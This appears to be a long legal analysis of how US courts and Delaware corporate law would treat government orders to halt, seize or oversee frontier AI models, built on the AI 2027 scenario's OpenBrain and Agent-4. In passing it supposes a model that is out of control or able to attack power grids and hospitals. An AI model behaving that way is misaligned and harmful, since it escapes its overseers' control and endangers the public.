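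Model weights are probably property under the Takings Clause. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto gave to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Revealing a trade secret can destroy its value even if the owner still has a copy. But Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after Congress made clear how the agency could use it, because the company accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products. A lab that handed over weights on known terms, under a framework like the one from June 2026, would have the same problem.

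Officials who took over a rival's data center would normally have to pay for it, but they might owe nothing if they only pushed the rival out of a rented one. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a below-market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Court held that the government had frustrated the buyer's contract without taking it. A court would probably treat a rival that lost its booked machines to a rated order the same way. Since section 707 of the DPA also protects the cloud company from liability, the rival might bear the whole loss.

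The claim to payment is weakest under Order A, because officials acquire nothing and governments may often prevent serious harm without paying compensation. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had made landowners cut down cedar trees that carried a disease dangerous to nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court did not require the state to pay for the trees.

### Code, speech and quiet pressure

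Even if code counts as speech, its protection depends on why officials restrict it. Courts apply their strictest test when the government objects to what someone is saying, and usually a milder one when it has another reason. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed a law that would ban the app in the US unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law raised a free speech issue, but it applied the milder test because Congress had been worried about China collecting Americans' data, and it upheld the law. Courts would probably apply the milder test to Order A if officials cited the model's ability to attack power grids, and the strictest test if officials objected to its political answers.

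A lab could separately object to forced retraining as compelled speech, because the government normally can't make people express its views. The same objection to order B would be weaker, because handing over existing weights doesn't require the lab to say anything new.

Officials can also suppress speech without giving an order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook insurers' violations if they stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct would violate the First Amendment, because officials may persuade companies but may not coerce them into punishing someone else's speech.

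This could matter for order D. Suppose an official on the committee reminds OpenBrain's executives that the FTC is investigating them, then suggests that a researcher stop posting about Agent-4. If OpenBrain fired her, she could use *Vullo* against the official, but she would have to prove that the official's pressure caused the firing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who said officials had pressured platforms to remove their posts lost for lack of standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. If OpenBrain's executives had also voted for secrecy, the government would argue that the company made its own choice.

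### Deference and secret evidence

The government usually replies that judges should defer to officials on national security, and that argument succeeded in Anthropic's Washington case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May 19 hearing questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth. The same two formed the majority in September. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision.

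In California, Lin accepted that officials deserve deference but found little to defer to except Michael's belated memo. She wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

A joint committee would probably leave a much fuller record, which could help either side. A judge would hesitate to interfere if the minutes showed officials discussing a planned attack on a power grid, but deference would be much harder to justify if the minutes showed OpenBrain's executives discussing the rival's market share.

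The government can also try to keep evidence out of court through the state secrets privilege. A department head formally tells the judge that disclosure would endanger national security, and the judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of that, sometimes without seeing the documents. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's refusal to release it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret.

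A case can continue without the secret evidence, but sometimes too little evidence remains to decide it. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft, and the contractors blamed the Navy for withholding technology they needed. The Court concluded that no court could decide that question without exposing secrets, so it left both sides where they were. A lab that challenged a committee clause in a classified contract could get the same result, which would let the government keep any model weights it already had.

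### Emergency relief and how far it reaches

The rival can't wait for a final judgment while its machines sit idle, so it would ask for a temporary restraining order, which can last about two weeks, and then a preliminary injunction for the rest of the case. For an injunction, a judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it faces irreparable harm, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires.

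Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit used a similar test in Anthropic's Washington case and accepted that the company's financial losses were irreparable because Anthropic couldn't recover them from the government later. Those losses didn't outweigh the Pentagon's interests. A lost training run might also count as irreparable. But if officials had credible evidence that the rival's model was dangerous, most judges would probably leave the order in place at first, because wrongly lifting it could lead to deaths, a greater harm than the money the rival would lose in a two-week delay.

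A plaintiff who defeats a committee decision in court may not be able to block it for anyone else. Judges used to block some federal policies for the whole country, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* counts 25 such cases in the first hundred days of Trump's second term. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* that judges probably can't issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs "complete relief".

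That limit hardly matters if order C targets one rival. It would matter if the Commerce Department turned the committee's recommendation into a rule for every lab, because the labs that hadn't sued might remain bound by it. Their options would include a class action, which Sohoni (2026) lists among the routes *CASA* left open, and asking the court to cancel the rule itself under the APA. Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* notes that the Supreme Court expressly didn't decide whether the APA allows this. Lin did cancel one of Anthropic's designations in August 2026, more than a year after *CASA*.

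### Months for a ruling, weeks for a model

The steel companies got a final answer in less than two months. Anthropic waited much longer:

| Government action | Emergency ruling | Ruling on whether the action was lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | Refused after one day; granted after three weeks, then suspended | After 55 days |
| Anthropic designation under § 3252, March 3, 2026 | Granted after 23 days | After 177 days |
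| Anthropic designation under § 4713, March 3, 2026 | Refused after 36 days | After 206 days |

The slowest of these was an expedited case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and it isn't over. On November 18, the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

If the committee voted for order C in mid-October 2027 and the case took 206 days, the ruling would come in May 2028, about six months after the trailing labs in *AI 2027* sell most of their computing power. An earlier emergency ruling, made on incomplete evidence, would therefore decide most of what mattered to the rival. The government can also rely on several laws at once. It lost one of the two Anthropic cases, but as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed, it needed only one win to create risks for Anthropic's customers.

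A short order may end before any court rules on it. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit when Lutnick lifted the June export controls. Courts normally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they make an exception for actions that are too brief to litigate and likely to affect the same plaintiff again. A lab that had already been through one three-week shutdown could argue that it should expect another.

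### When the lab agrees

In *AI 2027*, the rivals' leaders accept the merger and file no lawsuits. Courts can't start cases, and federal courts don't advise on whether an arrangement is lawful. If OpenBrain consented to the committee and the rivals accepted its decisions, an unlawful committee could operate for years because nobody in a position to sue wanted to.

Customers who lost access to a model could still sue the government, but they would have to show that the government caused the shutdown and that OpenBrain didn't choose it on its own. A journalist could sue for the committee's records under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Shareholders might have separate claims against OpenBrain's directors.

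A company that had agreed to the committee could also challenge it in court later. In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), taxpayers agreed to let a special judge hear their case, lost, and then claimed that his appointment was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court considered the claim despite their consent, because it concerned the structure of government, but ruled against them. Courts don't have to hear such late claims, and they would be less willing to hear one from a lab that had sat on the committee for two years before objecting.

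The government might also bring the dispute to court. If it prosecuted an employee for revealing what Agent-4 had done, or sued OpenBrain for ignoring a committee vote, the defendant wouldn't need standing to argue that the decision had no legal force.

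## Directors, shareholders and government stakes

When a lab agrees to a joint committee, its board of directors makes the promise. Most large American companies are Delaware corporations, and under Delaware law directors are supposed to run the company themselves. If the fictional OpenBrain were a Delaware corporation, its board would need a lawful way to let five officials vote on what happens to Agent-4.

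### Can a board give away its decisions?

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless its certificate of incorporation (usually called its charter) provides otherwise. Section 141(c) lets the board give its powers to committees, but only directors can be members. The board committees in the White House Accord meet that condition, but the ten-seat committee doesn't because its five officials aren't directors.

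OpenBrain could elect the officials to its board, but they would then have to serve both the company and the public. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, also counts a company's financial interests as those of any federal employee who sits on its board. Without a waiver, the officials couldn't take part in the government's own decisions about OpenBrain. The government could nominate private citizens instead, but they would owe their loyalty to OpenBrain and couldn't simply follow the President's instructions.

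The board could also sign a contract promising to follow the committee's votes. Ordinary business contracts often limit directors, as when a bank forbids a borrower to take on more debt. Courts have been more skeptical of contracts that change who has authority to run the company.

The main dispute concerned the investment bank Moelis & Company. Just before its stock-market listing in 2014, it agreed to get its founder's approval for 18 kinds of decisions, which covered almost everything a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the approval requirements violated section 141(a). He acknowledged that such agreements were common, but wrote that "the statute prevails" when common practice conflicts with it.

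Delaware's legislature changed the statute that summer. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* notes that Laster himself had suggested lawmakers could specify what stockholder agreements may do. Under the new section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, a company can make governance contracts with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding § 141(a)". It can promise to take certain actions, to avoid others, or to get the consent of other "persons or bodies" before acting. The contract still can't override the company's charter.

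On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case* (Stark, 2026) explains that the court treated any conflict with section 141(a) as making the agreement voidable, meaning it stands unless someone challenges it in time. The fund had waited too long. The court did not decide whether the approval requirements were lawful, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis on Procedure Not Policy*. Shareholders who object to a joint committee would therefore need to sue within about three years of the agreement, even if the committee hasn't yet done anything they dislike.

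In *AI 2027*, an amended Pentagon contract creates the committee. The government apparently owns no OpenBrain stock, so Section 122(18) wouldn't cover that contract. OpenBrain's lawyers could argue that the contract is an ordinary business deal. That argument would be convincing if the company had only promised to let officials test models before release, but much less convincing if the committee could decide anything about OpenBrain's best models, because those models are most of its business.

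The government could fix this cheaply by buying one share. "Persons or bodies" is probably broad enough to include a ten-seat committee. The firmest basis would be an amendment to OpenBrain's charter giving the committee some of the board's powers. That would need a shareholder vote, and the committee's members would probably owe the same duties as directors when using those powers.

### What directors owe shareholders

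Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess a business decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. Most large companies also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. A board that read the memo about Agent-4, took expert advice and voted to stop the model would be very hard to sue, even if a competitor then took all its customers.

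A board that ignored the memo might face a greater legal risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business. Shareholders could make a similar argument against a lab whose directors had no way of learning that a model was out of control.

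Directors face more legal risk from conflicts of interest than from bad judgment. If the leaders of the trailing labs in *AI 2027* traded their companies' computing power for places in the merged project, shareholders could claim that they had broken their duty of loyalty. The leaders would then have to prove that the deal was fair, unless disinterested directors or shareholders had properly approved it. The token payments in the story would make fairness difficult to prove.

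Delaware also requires a shareholder vote before a company sells substantially all its assets, and selling most of a lab's computing power might count as such a sale. The scenario's assumption that the rivals file no lawsuits is too narrow, because their chief executives can agree not to sue the government but can't stop their own shareholders from suing them.

In a public benefit corporation (PBC), such as OpenAI or Anthropic, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

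The test for this balancing is lenient. Directors satisfy it if they are informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. This makes order A easier to justify, even at a large cost to shareholders. It also gives directors a reason to refuse order B, since they could turn down a generous price for the weights because they thought the government would use the model dangerously.

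Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, even if a model has harmed them. Only shareholders can, and they must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of its shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50 in November, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares. At the offering price, 2% of the company would have been worth about $22 billion, so the listing made far more investors able to sue.

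Few courts have ruled on these questions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Order A would be such a test.

### OpenAI: a foundation above the board

OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, had negotiated the terms. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation began with about 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove the Group's directors.

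Under those terms, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends meetings of the Group's board as an observer. When the Group's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

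OpenAI has therefore already given much of the power in order A to a body outside the Group's board. The Group's directors could accept a joint committee as an additional check if the Foundation agreed. They would find it much harder to let a 6–4 vote release a model that the Safety and Security Committee had stopped. That would undercut the 2025 terms, which require OpenAI to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes. The attorneys general could go to court if they thought the Foundation was abandoning its charitable duties.

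The Foundation's legal power to refuse may be hard to use. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days.

### Anthropic: founders and trustees

Anthropic has divided control of its board between its founders and an independent trust. When it first described the trust, in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it planned for five trustees with no financial stake in the company to gain the power to choose a majority of the directors over time. The company has since gone public, on November 19, 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes two special shares:

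- **Class F** carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The seven co-founders hold it through a company called Founder LLC.
- **Class T** belongs to the trust and elects four of the seven directors.

The trust does not fully control its majority. According to Head Topics, it elects three directors by itself, but the fourth can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Shareholders elect the remaining three directors in a general vote, where the founders hold 50.1%.

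If that account is right, the three founder-elected directors and the seventh director could vote 4–3 to accept a joint committee over the objections of the trust's other directors. The trust could replace those three but couldn't remove the seventh on its own. It also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the prospectus, goes further and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

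Public investors have little say because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic also warned them in its filing, before they bought, that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An investor who complained about order A would have to explain why that warning wasn't enough.

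Anthropic's directors would still have to consider the cost. The company had committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering raised more. It could probably survive without its best model for several months, but a permanent ban would leave it paying for computers it had little use for.

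On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe. He added that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise does not rule out a joint committee, but Anthropic would have difficulty explaining one it had accepted under threat.

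### Meta, Alphabet and xAI: ask the founder

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have founders' shares with ten votes each. These give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and give Larry Page and Sergey Brin a majority at Alphabet if they vote together. Neither company is a PBC, so its directors would have to justify order A as good for shareholders in the long run. That is easy if the model might otherwise attack a hospital and expose the company to lawsuits.

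xAI gave up its PBC status in 2024 and became part of SpaceX in early 2026. SpaceX's own listing in June concentrated power with Elon Musk, The Straits Times reported. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before they can sue on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's offering price, 3% was worth about $53 billion, so a company that adopted the full limit would have very few shareholders able to sue.

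| Lab | Who could accept a joint committee | Who could refuse it or force a change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Group's directors | The Foundation, by replacing them; the attorneys general, by going to court |
| Anthropic | Any four of the seven directors | The other directors if they have four votes; the founders or the trust, by replacing some directors |
| Meta | The board, with Zuckerberg's support | Zuckerberg |
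| Alphabet | The board, with Page's and Brin's support | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| xAI | SpaceX's board, with Musk's support | Musk |

At the last three companies, the government would need to persuade only one or two people. It could therefore set up a committee quickly, but a founder who changed his mind could end it just as quickly unless the contract or charter prevented him from withdrawing.

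### The US Steel golden share

The government could also become a shareholder. A golden share lets its holder block certain decisions, no matter how little of the company they own. The government got one in US Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for about $14 billion.

The legal basis for the government's golden share in US Steel was section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. President Biden had blocked the takeover of US Steel. President Trump allowed it on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which provided for the golden share. The President can use the share to stop US Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing certain plants early. The government also appoints one director.

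In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick told the company that the President would use the golden share to veto it.

A golden share in OpenBrain could provide order A if OpenBrain's charter barred the company from releasing or running a model without the holder's consent. It would be less useful for order B, since a right to block decisions doesn't include a right to receive the weights. The charter could require the holder to follow the ten-seat committee's vote, but the President would probably prefer to keep the decision for himself.

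Section 721 doesn't expire with the Act's compulsory powers, but it applies only to foreign transactions. Officials could try to use it when a foreign investor seeks control of a lab, or a smaller stake with access to sensitive technology. Any conditions they set would have to address risks from that transaction. A lab with only American investors could grant a golden share voluntarily, but officials couldn't use section 721 to demand one.

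### Intel and the plans for AI stakes

Two months after the US Steel deal, the government agreed to buy nearly 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that the purchase made the government Intel's largest shareholder. The government got no board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*) and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It therefore has far less control over Intel than over US Steel, even though it paid nothing in the US Steel deal.

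The money for the Intel stake came from subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. The statute lets the Commerce Department use grants, loans and "other transactions", but critics questioned whether Congress had meant to let officials exchange subsidies for shares. The Pentagon's investment in the mining company MP Materials had a firmer legal basis in Title III of the DPA. The Pentagon paid $400 million for stock that could give it about 15% of the company. Title III might support a similar investment in an AI company, if the money served a defense need and Congress had appropriated it.

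Officials would need specific authorization from Congress to buy most of OpenBrain and run it as a government laboratory. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it.

The proposals of 2026 are much smaller. In June, Trump said he would look into giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the government, then worth nearly $43 billion. Moon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute the same share. The shares might go into a public fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. SAN reported that such a fund would probably need an act of Congress. The government hadn't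 confirmed the talks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. Anthropic was reportedly not involved in earlier discussions about giving the government equity.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of AI companies and have seats on their boards. *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) contrasts this with Altman's idea, which includes no board seats.

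A 5% stake wouldn't give officials a vote on models at any of these labs. At OpenAI, for example, the Foundation would still choose the directors. But the stake would make the government a stockholder, so under section 122(18) the government and the lab could sign a contract that let officials approve releases. That contract would matter more to a joint committee than the size of the stake.

Thubron reports that critics warn the government could have a conflict of interest as both shareholder and regulator of these companies. In the case of order C, if the government owned 5% of OpenBrain and none of its rival, the rival could argue that officials, as well as OpenBrain's executives, stood to profit from stopping the rival's training run.

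### The AIG rescue

The insurer AIG gave up far more than 5% in the 2008 financial crisis. That September, it was about to run out of money. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it up to $85 billion at about 12% interest, and demanded 79.9% of the company in return. AIG's board accepted without a shareholder vote because the alternative was bankruptcy. Former shareholders then spent years trying to get compensation.

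Starr International, AIG's largest shareholder before the rescue, sued in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2015, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve had the power to make the loan but not to demand ownership in return. He still awarded Starr nothing, reasoning that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and left its shareholders with nothing.

On appeal, in *Starr International v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that Starr couldn't bring the claim about the 79.9% stake. If AIG had given up its stock too cheaply, the loss was AIG's, and so was the right to sue. AIG's board had decided in January 2013 not to join the lawsuit. The appeals court threw out Wheeler's ruling that the government had acted illegally, but did not decide whether he was right. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

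Starr argued that shareholders could sue directly because the government had taken value and voting power from them in particular. At the time, Delaware had an exception that allowed direct suits over some deals favoring a controlling shareholder, but the Federal Circuit found the exception didn't apply. Delaware's Supreme Court abolished it in 2021, so a lab's shareholders would have a weaker argument for suing directly than Starr had.

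Starr separately sued the New York Fed for breaching the duties that Delaware law imposes on a controlling shareholder. Starr lost in 2014, when the federal appeals court in New York held that state law couldn't impose those duties on the bank during the rescue.

The AIG case suggests that a court may not undo a lab's agreement just because the government applied pressure. AIG's board had only hours to decide and no good alternative, but its acceptance still affected the litigation that followed. If a lab gave the government a golden share to avoid ruin, its shareholders would probably be in a similar position.

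### What shareholders could get under orders A and B

If OpenBrain's board agrees to order A, a shareholder who sues will probably get no money and has almost no chance of getting the model switched back on. The business judgment rule protects the decision unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the shareholder can undo the agreement that created the committee. A shareholder with a proper purpose can ask for board minutes and other formal records, but the company can often keep sensitive parts confidential.

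Secrecy would improve the shareholder's chances in court. A listed company usually has to report a major contract outside its ordinary business within four business days. Securities rules exempt classified information, but OpenBrain's own memo about Agent-4 might not qualify. If the company agreed to withdraw its best model and then told investors that the model was selling well, people who bought shares on that basis could sue for their losses. Order D could therefore cost OpenBrain more in court than order A.

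OpenBrain's directors must obey a valid government order to stop the model. The company could challenge the order, but shareholders generally couldn't do so on its behalf. They would have to ask the board to sue, or persuade a judge that the directors couldn't decide the matter fairly. A board that wanted to stay on good terms with the government would usually be free to decline, as AIG's was.

Voluntary compliance with order B gives shareholders slightly stronger grounds for a challenge. Delaware allows a company to do any lawful business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority", so the board can license the weights to the government. If it did so for free, shareholders could claim the board wasted company property, but the board could cite security help, future contracts or the public benefit in the company's charter. OpenBrain would keep its own copy, so this probably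 wouldn't count as a sale of substantially all its assets. Giving the government the only copy might count as such a sale, and shareholders would then get a vote. At most of the labs above, the founders would decide that vote.

If officials take the weights by force, the claim for compensation and any money from it would belong to OpenBrain. The amount could be smaller than expected, because the government could use Wheeler's reasoning to argue that a model too dangerous to release had little commercial value. OpenBrain would have to prove that it could have sold the model safely, and the same memo about Agent-4 might be in evidence.
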